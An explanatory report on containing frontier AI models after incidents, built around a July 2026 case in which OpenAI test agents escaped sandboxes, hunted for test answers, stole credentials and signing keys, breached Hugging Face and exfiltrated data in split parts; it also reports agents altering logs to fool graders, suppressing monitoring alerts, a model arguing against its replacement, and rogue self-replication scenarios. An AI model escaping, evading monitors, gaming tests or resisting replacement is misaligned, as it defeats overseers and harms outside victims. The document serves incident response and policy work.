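California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The developer chooses the measures, so a company could comply with fairly weak security as long as it described that security honestly.

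In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to many foreign destinations. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Even if enforced, the rule would have restricted where companies could send their weights without setting a general standard for protecting them from theft within the United States.

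US law punishes the theft of trade secrets, and Gekker and colleagues report that a court has convicted the former Google engineer accused of taking AI files. A conviction may deter other insiders, but it cannot retrieve stolen copies.

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which two representatives, one from each party, planned to introduce in July 2026. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous, and would require the companies to build the technical capacity to do so. A company could shut down its running servers and still have unencrypted checkpoints in storage, so how well the bill prevented redeployment would depend on whether "shut down" also covered the stored copies.

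## Shutting down every copy after an incident

A developer that knows where a model is running can stop it within minutes. Keeping it stopped takes more work, partly because other teams may be running modified versions under different names. A full lockdown has seven parts:

1. Stop every running copy, including those in training, testing and internal research, and clear the weights from the servers' memory.
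2. Block new launches, including queued jobs and automatic restarts.
3. Revoke every credential the system held or could have read, and replace any signing keys that could produce new ones.
4. Lock the stored checkpoints so that nobody can load one without fresh approval.
5. Trace derivative models and decide which of them to stop as well.
6. Preserve the logs, notes and files that investigators will need.
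7. Name the people who may authorise a restart.

Responders should block new launches at the same moment they stop the running copies, or slightly before. If they stop the copies first, recovery software may bring them back before the block is in place. On the NVIDIA cluster described earlier, a standby program needed only about five seconds.

Stopping an agent quickly can also destroy evidence, because cutting the power erases whatever exists only in memory. Investigators usually lose little if the agent's session log is on another machine. If something important exists only in memory, responders can cut off the agent's network access and copy the memory before ending the process. But that leaves the agent running for longer, and if it has already escaped one sandbox, responders have good reason to doubt that the isolation will contain it.

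### The breach of Hugging Face

The fullest public account of a lockdown is OpenAI's report on the July 2026 incident. That month, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. It ran them as agents, with some safeguards switched off, in sandboxes meant to have no internet access. The agents exchanged messages through an internal service that supplied software packages, and from 8 July they exploited a flaw in that service to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions to their test tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they used exposed login details and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break into parts of its production infrastructure, obtain more credentials and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI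 connected it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI had missed several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity made the package service unavailable, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, but the evaluations resumed on 7 July and agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response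 did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents.

### From the first alert to the last known checkpoint

The lockdown itself began with another alert, on 19 July. The times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual activity in the research systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the hacking evaluation |
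| 20 July | OpenAI blocks the evaluation from starting again, removes 22 administrator accounts created by agents and cuts off outbound network access for sandboxed research work |
| By 23 July | Staff report that all work involving the internal model family has stopped and that its weights are locked |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the internal model and its derivatives |
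| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another checkpoint from the same family |

The first measures targeted only one evaluation. Blocking it was sensible, since every agent involved in the breach was working on a hacking test. But another research job could still have loaded the same weights, and OpenAI did not report the whole model family shut down until up to three days later. A launch block works better if it also stops any job from loading the weights.

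The entries for 23 and 25 July are hard to reconcile. If all work with the family had stopped by 23 July, no training or inference of the internal model should have been left to stop two days later. The earlier report may have covered only the jobs responders knew about, or the later step may have applied a temporary stop more widely. Either way, outsiders should treat a report that everything has stopped as provisional.

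The checkpoint was discovered on 29 July, ten days after the alert and at least six days after staff had reported the family shut down. OpenAI describes it as "low-traffic" and says it had to shut the checkpoint down, so it was probably still answering a few requests. A search that started with the busiest servers could easily have missed it.

An inventory of stored files might have listed the checkpoint without showing that it was running. Responders need to compare the inventory with a list of the programs running on the company's GPUs. They need to investigate any program using weights that aren't in the inventory, and any checkpoint that staff marked as inactive but a server recently opened.

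Two independent searches can also give a rough idea of how much is still missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations:

estimated total = copies found by search A × copies found by search B ÷ copies found by both

Suppose one team searches storage and finds 40 copies, another searches GPU job records and finds 30, and 24 copies appear on both lists. The estimated total is 50. The teams have found 46 different copies between them, so about four are probably still missing. The estimate will be too low if some copies are hard for both teams to find, such as an idle checkpoint saved under an unusual name.

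Shutdown would be safer if it didn't depend on finding every copy. If servers need permission from the key service every four hours to keep running, as in the arrangement described earlier, the developer can refuse permission for the entire model family. A copy running from a forgotten checkpoint would then shut down within four hours, but only if the checkpoint was encrypted and registered as part of the family from the beginning.

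### Moving and rekeying the checkpoints

After stopping the models, OpenAI isolated the family's checkpoints in restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began rekeying them. Each step deals with a different way of getting the weights back. Restricted storage lets fewer people and programs read the files. But moving a file between storage systems usually copies it, so the original stays usable until someone deletes it. Even then, backups and caches may remain.

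Rekeying is necessary because someone may have obtained the old key. On 19 July, agents read 956 entries in a service where OpenAI kept passwords and keys. If any of those entries could open stored weights, moving the files without changing the key would not have been enough.

In the encryption scheme described earlier, a data key encrypts the weight file and a master key encrypts the data key. Replacing the master key takes moments because only the data key has to be encrypted again, but anyone who already has the data key can still open the file. Replacing the data key is more thorough but slower, because the weights themselves have to be decrypted and encrypted again. Reading a 12 TB checkpoint, the size given earlier for a resumable copy of a trillion-parameter model, would take about 2.7 hours at 10 Gbit/s. Reading a hundred would take 11 days over a single connection, although several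 machines could share the work. Any machine that does this briefly holds the unencrypted weights, so it has to be isolated too.

The time involved may explain why OpenAI reported in August only that rekeying had begun. Until rekeying finishes, the lockdown depends partly on the restricted storage's access rules, which an intruder with administrator credentials might be able to change. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, while METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed the models' behaviour. Such a behaviour review helps explain why the agents attacked, but it does not show that every checkpoint was found and locked.

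### Which related models to stop

After the breach, OpenAI locked the internal model family, which did most of the damage, but kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved. Customers use GPT-5.6 with outer safeguards that the evaluation lacked, so treating it differently is reasonable as long as nobody runs the same weights without those safeguards. A developer therefore needs to approve each combination of weights and safeguards, because a rule that allows GPT-5.6 without specifying safeguards would also allow the version that took part in the attack.

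Deciding which derivatives to stop also requires judgement. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July used a different internal model, related to OpenAI's next model, Astra. OpenAI stressed that this internal model had been through different post-training. Stopping every model with a common ancestor could shut down most of a company's products, but a lightly retrained version with the same fault would keep running if the company stopped only exact copies.

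A workable rule is to find the stage of training where the fault arose and stop every model that went through it. OpenAI's review of one training run found that agents' unauthorised messages became more serious as the run progressed. Under this rule, models that branched off before that run could stay in use after testing, while those that branched off during or after it would be stopped. The rule is unclear when a fault builds up over several stages. It also needs to cover models trained on the faulty model's answers, which may have learned some of its behaviour. A search for copied files would miss these models because they contain none of its weights.

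### Credentials and evidence left behind

OpenAI revoked the credentials that agents were using on 5 July, but this did not keep them out. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package service used to sign new credentials. Earlier activity had also left signing-key material in a part of the service that anyone on the network could read, and agents running a different model used it to regain administrator access six days later. They could have done so even if the first agents had already been shut down.

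Responders therefore have to copy evidence somewhere agents can't reach and then delete the original. OpenAI preserved files that the agents had stored in an outside account before removing them from public view. Responders soon found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own incident. This was an important clue that the two companies were investigating the same attack. If OpenAI had only deleted the files, the connection might have taken longer to find.

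OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the servers it knew the agents had compromised and started rebuilding the whole cluster. Wiping and rebuilding is safer than removing an intruder's changes one by one, because responders may miss some. The material that agents read on 19 July also included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might have been able to interfere with the tool's records, so investigators need logs from a separate system.

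### Thirty minutes to decide

After the incident, OpenAI expanded its use of automated monitors that examine a model's written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light, and the most serious alerts page responders at any hour. Once paged, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is a false positive. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

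Under the new rule, responders must justify letting an evaluation continue. On 27 June, they knew that the alert reflected real activity but let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have made that activity a reason to pause. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03, so a 30-minute limit would have required a pause by 12:33. Responders began stopping the evaluation more than five hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents read the 956 stored passwords and keys, took control of an underlying server and created a new administrator account.

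The comparison makes the rule look slightly better than it should, because a security tool, not the new monitors, raised the 19 July alert. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident closely.

In August, OpenAI was also building a system to end evaluations automatically if the people it had paged did not respond within a short time, and tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, job or task. Automatic shutdown suits evaluations because a false alarm usually means only some lost computing time and a repeated test. It would be riskier for a public service that hospitals or utilities might rely on.

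Both the 30-minute rule and the automatic shutdown depend on an alert reaching the system. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The automatic shutdown should therefore also trigger when the monitor stops sending its regular signal. Otherwise, an agent could prevent the shutdown by disabling the monitor.

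The 30-minute rule applies to pausing an activity, which is much less than a lockdown because the stored weights remain available and other teams can keep using the model. OpenAI said its new response plan would specify who decides on further steps, including isolating systems and approving their restoration. In the meantime, each job that restarted an affected model needed approval, and the models had restricted network access and additional monitoring. People whose project is waiting for the model should not be the ones who approve its restart.

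### RAND's advice a year earlier

Somani, Friedman and colleagues had identified some of these problems in a July 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They studied incidents in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain a general-purpose AI system. They found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in companies' published safety frameworks. OpenAI's decision to let the evaluation continue on 27 June is an example of what can happen without a threshold. The severity levels OpenAI has since promised would address the problem within that company, but other developers could still set different thresholds.

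Somani and colleagues also advised developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. OpenAI's response on 20 July was flexible enough to block one evaluation without shutting down the company's other work, but finding the rest of the model family took much longer. The RAND researchers warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Even without superintelligence, OpenAI's agents had been online for 11 days before the alert that led to the lockdown.

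Another recommendation was to write escalation procedures in advance and practise them regularly. A useful exercise would be to pick a model family that is about to be retired, order a lockdown without warning the teams that use it, and measure how long responders take to find the last copy. In July 2026, finding the last copy took at least ten days from the alert. An exercise might have exposed the problem when there was no attack to deal with.

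Somani and colleagues also recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents, protect employees who raise concerns, and help strengthen the security of model weights. They did not explain how to lock a checkpoint or trace a derivative, so a developer would still need its own detailed procedure.

### Bills in Congress and California's lawsuit

US lawmakers have proposed emergency powers over dangerous AI systems, and California has gone to court. These measures differ in how fully they cover the weights that remain after a shutdown.

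| Measure | Latest reported status | Running copies | Stored copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and still under consideration in mid-September | Companies would have to be able to stop them, and the government could order them to | Companies would have to preserve the weights after an order, but not list or lock the copies |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and still in committee in mid-September | The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development | Unclear |
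| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed on 16 November 2026, with no ruling yet | The state wants the court to require better monitoring and safer testing | No specific demand reported |

The posted text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if a company offers them to outsiders and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The company would have to be able to shut the system down, stop inference and cut off users. If it disobeyed an order that the Department of Homeland Security issued after a serious incident, it could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, and an appeal would not suspend the order. Officials would get no direct access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, so the company would still operate the controls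 itself.

The bill does not define "shut down". A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which would help investigators. Moving the weights to locked storage would satisfy that duty, but so would leaving them where any researcher could load them. Officials would have to verify that the company had obeyed, for example by audit or inspection, but an inspector checking an order to stop inference might have no reason to look at the stored weights. The department could perhaps fix this by covering stored weights in its order, because the bill's list of possible actions is not exhaustive. An explicit duty to list and lock every copy would be more reliable.

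The bill would require officials writing the rules to consider milder measures too, including moving services that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The replacement may share the fault that caused the shutdown.

The bill might not have applied to the model behind the Hugging Face breach. It covers systems that companies offer to third parties, and OpenAI's prototype was for internal research only. It also excludes incidents within "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the whole attack was part of such a test, and the government could reply that breaking into another company went well beyond it. The posted draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so its drafters could not have known about the case. The department could later change by rule which companies and systems the law covers.

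On 6 August, the bill's Democratic sponsor said that Congress needed to pass it that year (Congressman Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). That looked difficult by mid-September, when the House had only a few days left before a break lasting until after the midterm elections.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI developers to publish information about their models, write risk-management plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order could stop a training run, but it is unclear whether the company would also have to lock the checkpoints the run had already produced. The audits might reveal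 missing inventory entries, depending on what the auditors have to examine.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's main sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a conference in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November. He said Congress could then combine the bill with others for a vote in December. The bill could also affect state rules on protecting weights, since it would bring California's frontier safety law under federal control, according to the office of Lori Trahan, another sponsor. If the federal rule is weaker, stored copies could have less legal protection than they do now.

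In California's lawsuit over OpenAI's past conduct, Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of endangering the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading people about the models' safety. The claims are public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of those incidents were cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has produced since July.

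California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalties would be small for OpenAI unless the court counted a very large number of violations. A court order could have more effect on how OpenAI handles its models. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants to require the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. These would make another escape less likely, but they would not stop anyone from loading a checkpoint that OpenAI had failed to lock. A judge could also require OpenAI to keep an inventory of model copies or notify the state before a restart, if California asked for this and won.

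## Checking whether a copy has left, and acting if one has

A lockdown has no effect on a copy that left before it began. Investigators can't search every computer for one, so they must rely on records and show that nobody could have taken the weights without leaving a trace. How convincing this is depends on whether the records cover every route out and whether an intruder could have changed them.

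### Storage logs and key records

Storage systems can log each time an account reads a weight file. If the log is complete and every read matches a job that staff recognise, nobody copied the weights from that storage. Checking that the account had permission is not enough, because an intruder's read with a stolen token looks the same in the log as a read by the token's owner. According to OpenAI, agents gained access to tokens for the company's secrets service and its cloud identity system on 19 July 2026.

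An intruder may also change the log. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that an automated grader wouldn't notice they had cheated. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that graders and monitors saw, and it found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. This is some evidence that the records of the agents' own messages and tool use are reliable, but weaker evidence about logs on servers that agents had taken over completely. A successful alteration would also be harder to spot than a failed one.

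Developers can make later changes visible by linking the entries with hashes:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is the function that calculates the hash. Someone who edits an old entry would have to recalculate every later hash, and the newest hash would no longer match a copy kept on a separate system. The chain can't reveal an entry that the intruder prevented the server from writing, so it's best if a machine the intruder can't reach, such as the storage device itself, records the entries.

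If the weights are encrypted, investigators can also check the list of servers that received the key. A hundred servers that each restart once a day would add about 3,000 entries a month, which is few enough to read in full. If every server on the list is familiar, a thief who took only encrypted files probably can't open them. But the thief may have found an unencrypted checkpoint or taken over a server that already had the weights decrypted in memory, and neither would add an entry. Barnett warns that even with tamper-proof logs throughout training, someone might extract the weights through a side channel, the physical signals a chip gives off as it works.

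### Comparing traffic with the size of the model

If the total data sent out of the developer's sites is smaller than the smallest useful copy of the model, the weights can't have left over the network. That total has to cover the whole period when an intruder might have been active. At OpenAI, agents first used the package service to get online on 26 May, and the company cut off outbound access for sandboxed research work on 20 July, 55 days later.

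OpenAI has not published the size of its internal model, so the table uses the 1 TB example from earlier and a version compressed to 125 GB. The table shows how much hidden data per day, on average, would have been enough to move each one.

| Period under investigation | Full 1 TB | Compressed to 125 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 20 July (12 days) | 83 GB a day | 10 GB a day |
| 26 May to 20 July (55 days) | 18 GB a day | 2.3 GB a day |

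A large research network may well send out more data than this for ordinary reasons. Investigators then have to subtract the traffic they can explain, and a thief could have disguised the copy as part of that traffic. The comparison works much better for a network that should send out almost nothing.

It also fails if data leaves by a route nobody is measuring. On 19 July, agents created load balancers, which pass internet traffic on to servers. OpenAI says these potentially exposed a small part of its internal research infrastructure to the internet. A meter on the known exits might have missed anything sent that way, and it would not detect the theft of a disk.

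The July agents moved data discreetly. They encrypted a private 16 MB archive from Hugging Face, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. They also relayed a 731 MB file through OpenAI's package service. Even the larger file is less than a thousandth the size of a 1 TB model, so these transfers don't suggest that weights left. But an agent could split weights too, so searching for one very large file would be a poor test.

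### What outside reviewers can add

Reviewers can check whether a company has interpreted its records honestly, but they usually depend on the company for those records. Evidence from another organisation's systems is harder for the company, or an intruder in its network, to distort. In July, Hugging Face's own investigation found the address of OpenAI's package service and the agents' outside storage account, which helped confirm that the two companies were dealing with the same attack. An internet provider could similarly supply its own count of the data that left a developer's network.

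A review may also not address whether the weights left. The outside reviews of the July incident covered the models' behaviour and OpenAI's key findings, which is not the same as a published finding that the weights stayed put. To be useful here, a review would have to specify which copies, dates and logs it covered. It would also have to examine past activity because, as Barnett points out, surveillance of a developer can begin after the weights have already gone.

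### The argument over proof

In the weeks after OpenAI disclosed the July incident, some critics demanded that the company show no copy of the model was running on someone else's computer. They wanted developers to show this after every sandbox escape. They argued that AI systems had tried to copy their own weights in earlier experiments, and that other dangerous industries have to produce detailed evidence that they are safe.

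Sceptics replied that nothing in the public record suggested a theft of weights. Inference normally runs on separate servers from the sandbox, and they expected a company to guard those servers far better than the sandbox, since a competitor could use or study stolen weights. They also thought that an agent moving through OpenAI's own network towards the weights would have set off more alerts than one escaping to the internet. They therefore thought the attack on Hugging Face barely changed the odds that the weights had left OpenAI's network.

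The critics accepted that a theft was unlikely but still wanted evidence. Outsiders had assumed that the servers were separate, but few of them had seen the network. Eleven days passed between the agents getting back online and the alert that led to the lockdown, although it had also seemed reasonable to assume that OpenAI was closely watching a model with some safeguards switched off. A company can't disclose a theft it hasn't noticed. Some critics added that an agent could keep operating with stolen credentials even if its weights never moved.

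Both sides have a point, and a little arithmetic shows how they fit together. If p is the chance of a theft before anyone checks, and d is the chance that the check would have caught one, then after a check that finds nothing:

remaining chance of theft = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 1%. If a thorough check that would catch 90% of thefts finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If a weak check that would catch 30% finds nothing, it falls only to 0.7%. If nobody checks, it stays at 1%. The sceptics' argument about separate servers is a good reason to start with a low p, but it can't replace the check. The critics can't have certainty, because d never reaches 100%, but they can reasonably ask OpenAI to say what it checked so that others can judge d.

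### What OpenAI has and has not said

In its account of the attack, its response and its planned changes, OpenAI does not say whether agents read or copied any weights. It cites no key-release records and gives no total for outgoing traffic. OpenAI says the activity did not affect its customer data, product functionality or availability, but weights can be stolen without affecting any of those. The decision to lock and rekey the checkpoints does not settle the question either, since a cautious company would do that whether or not weights had been taken.

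Some details make a theft of the weights seem unlikely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for test answers, and OpenAI describes them taking code, datasets and credentials. But in one run on 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a group of servers in OpenAI's cloud and obtained the tokens for its secrets and identity services. OpenAI does not say whether those tokens could have given access to the weight storage.

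OpenAI says the protections it has introduced since the incident include detecting data theft and unusual traffic volumes. It doesn't say how complete its earlier traffic records were, so it might not be able to publish traffic totals for May and June. It could still say which systems held the weights, whether any credential the agents obtained could reach them, and who outside the company had confirmed this.

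### Finding a copy and having it switched off

If a copy turns up elsewhere, the developer first needs to know whether it is a file that people can download or a model that someone is running. A takedown request can get a hosting site to remove a file. It won't remove copies people have already downloaded, but it may be worthwhile if few people have downloaded the file. Barnett thinks that authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading beyond a limited group, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody in the group had made another copy.

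If a copy is running, the most useful contact is whoever operates the hardware. A cloud company can suspend the account, disconnect the servers and preserve their disks as evidence. It will want good evidence before cutting off a paying customer. A watermark in the weights would help, and if the suspected copy answers requests, the developer can send the same questions to the original and compare the answers. The provider may not have noticed anything wrong, because a customer's application can be taken over without a breach of the provider's own systems. Agents did this in July on the cloud platform Modal, which confirmed that its own platform and isolation were not compromised. Confidential computing could make a copy even harder to find, because it hides a customer's work from the cloud company as well as from thieves.

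*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists tracing the hardware as a task for any emergency shutdown. Switching the system off is fairly straightforward if it has reached only a few data centres that are easy to locate, but finding every copy could be effectively impossible if it has spread widely across personal computers. The difficulty of a shutdown therefore depends heavily on how much hardware the model needs.

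| What is running | Hardware needed | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of copies of a 1 TB model | Tens of thousands of GPUs | The operators of a few large data centres |
| One copy of a 1 TB model | 16 H100s, or one server with eight B300s | A cloud company, or police who have found a private server |
| A small model of up to about 30 billion parameters | One good computer, or less for the smallest | Whoever owns each machine |

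Today's frontier models need a large cluster for training but not for running, so governments searching for a copy can't limit themselves to the few sites with that many chips. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts at full power, far too little to stand out on a national electricity grid. Barnett considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

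Barnett proposes building location tracking that cannot be switched off into new AI chips, so that a chip works only if it reports where it is. He also suggests that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them towards renting chips remotely, which would keep the hardware in large, known data centres. Like chip licences, both measures would take years to have much effect.

While the search continues, possible victims can prepare for what the copy can do. If the model is good at hacking, that means replacing any credentials and fixing any software flaws it has encountered. Fixing known flaws won't be enough by itself. OpenAI told the maker of its package software about one vulnerability on 6 July, and within days agents had escaped through a different, previously unknown one. A developer that still has the original model could test it in isolation against the same software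 and warn others about any flaws it finds.

### Copies that keep themselves running

The police can arrest a thief who runs a stolen model, but METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication concerns AI systems that keep themselves going. Barnett draws on it to describe how such systems might acquire computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR for the view that the ability to replicate differs from other dangerous abilities because the system could operate beyond human oversight. The paper argues that shutting down servers or monitoring requests to the developer's service no longer works once an AI can replicate reliably.

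The same paper also argues that evolution should make the surviving population harder to remove, because copies that hide better or earn more money will outlast the others. But selection works only if the copies differ. Exact copies have the same weights, so at first they would differ only in their notes, software and hiding places. A copy would need further training before its underlying abilities changed.

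Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, objects that such fears are rarely grounded in computer science, in the limits that earlier self-spreading programs ran into, or in economics. Running a large model is indeed expensive. At Hyperstack's price of $64 an hour for 32 H100s, one copy costs about $560,000 a year. A thousand copies would cost $560 million and occupy 32,000 GPUs, which suppliers would be likely to notice. Stealing computing power would reduce the cost, but the theft might also attract attention. Limiting the number of rogue copies may therefore be much easier than eliminating them, since a few could remain hidden and each could run dozens of agents.

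It is uncertain whether current systems could manage this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the threshold at tasks that take weeks, and notes that in 2025 GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about two working days, and warns that its tests are unreliable beyond that point. The gap has narrowed quickly, but completing long software tasks doesn't show that a system could also pay its bills and stay hidden.

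Nobody has clear authority over a population of copies that have left. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep running elsewhere after an organisation believes it has decommissioned them. People could still trace the agents' actions to the organisation that first deployed them, but no single party could enforce a shutdown across all the systems they had reached. It is also unclear whether such a shutdown is technically possible. Axios reported in September 2026 that researchers do not yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade their kill switches.

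### Responses in proportion to the threat

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a graded response to an AI that is working against human control. The mildest measures are closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and using other AI to counter the rogue one. The next level includes shutting down parts of networks and denying the system computing power, with international coordination. The most severe measures extend to critical infrastructure such as the power supply, and may cause catastrophic damage in order to prevent something worse.

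At every level, responders contain the system, then remove the threat, and only then lift the restrictions, because an AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again once the networks come back. Gruetzemacher calls verification crucial and very challenging, but leaves both detection and verification outside the framework. A government that had shut down part of its network would have to decide when to reconnect it without knowing whether a copy remained.

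*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response.

Another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines the most extreme options for countering an AI that is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It covers three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, and leaves out local ones such as cutting the power to a data centre.

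The first is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field to a tenth, and data centres may have similar protection. Each explosion would expose only about 100,000 square kilometres to more than three-quarters of the peak strength. Exposing a tenth of the world's land to that level would take roughly 150 explosions, with enough time between them for the atmosphere to recover. The pulses might damage the power grid more than the AI's computers, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

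Shutting down the internet could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. Vermeer doubts that it would be fully effective, because the network is spread across the world and has many alternative routes. A copy with its weights and hardware in one place could also keep running offline. The shutdown would severely disrupt essential services.

The remaining option is specialised AI that would hunt down the rogue system or hinder its spread. This would be more precise than the other two options, but it is speculative. The specialised AI might itself escape control, and it might not work against a sophisticated opponent. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably. Vermeer also argues that governments should coordinate their plans before a crisis, because one country acting alone at short notice would take great risks and probably achieve too little.

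## Deciding whether to keep or delete a dangerous model

Governments have no reliable way to stop an AI that has spread around the world, so a lot depends on what a developer does with the copies it still controls. After a lockdown, the developer can put the model back into use, perhaps after further training, seal it by keeping an encrypted copy that nobody can run without new approval, or delete every copy.

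| Choice | What the developer can still do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Keep in use | Run, sell and retrain the model | Misuse, escape or theft through any system that runs it |
| Seal | Reopen the model for an investigation, a court or a test | Theft of the file and its key, or a later decision to relaunch |
| Delete | Train a similar model with the same methods | A forgotten or stolen copy, with no original to compare it with |

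Sealing a model is the natural first step after an incident because the developer can still delete it later, while deletion can't be undone. OpenAI locked its internal model family in July 2026 and now lists checkpoint encryption among its protections for GPT-6 Astra and similar models. It still has to decide how long to keep the locked models.

### Evidence and testing

An agent's logs record what it did. With the weights, investigators can also repeat the situation with one detail changed, as OpenAI did when it compared harnesses after the July breach. To find out when a fault arose, they need checkpoints from different points in training. A hundred resumable checkpoints of the one-trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples would need 1,200 TB of storage, and the developer would have to guard each one. Most of them stop being useful once investigators know which stage of training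 caused the fault.

Courts may need the weights too. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep relevant evidence, and a judge can penalise it for destroying that evidence. While California's lawsuit against OpenAI is open, deleting the July models would be legally risky. Keeping a sealed copy should normally be enough. If the developer gives the court the file's hash when it seals the model, either side can later check whether anyone has altered the file.

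A developer can also use the original model to identify a stolen copy, by comparing their answers, and to test whether software can withstand the model's attacks. Saving the model's answers to a fixed set of questions before deleting it might be enough to identify a copy. Those answers wouldn't help test a new security patch, but a newer model could probably test it just as well. There is therefore less reason to keep the old model for testing as newer models improve.

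### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise applies whether or not anyone is investigating the model.

When Anthropic retires a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use. It records any preferences the model expresses about future models, but doesn't promise to act on them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave broadly neutral answers about its retirement, and requested that the interviews be standardised and that users attached to a particular model get more help.

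Anthropic's reasons include the needs of those users and of researchers who study older models. Another is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and when the test left it no other option, it took what Anthropic calls concerning misaligned actions. The company thinks models may behave better if it changes how it retires them as well as how it trains them, but it cites no test of whether promising to preserve them has that effect. Its most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

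Anthropic's promise has no exception for a model that proves too dangerous to keep. It doesn't specify how securely the company will store the weights or who may access them. It also doesn't cover experimental models that never reached significant internal use, or most intermediate checkpoints. If the company failed, the promise would lapse just when the weights might pass to a new owner.

Storing a model costs very little compared with running it. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

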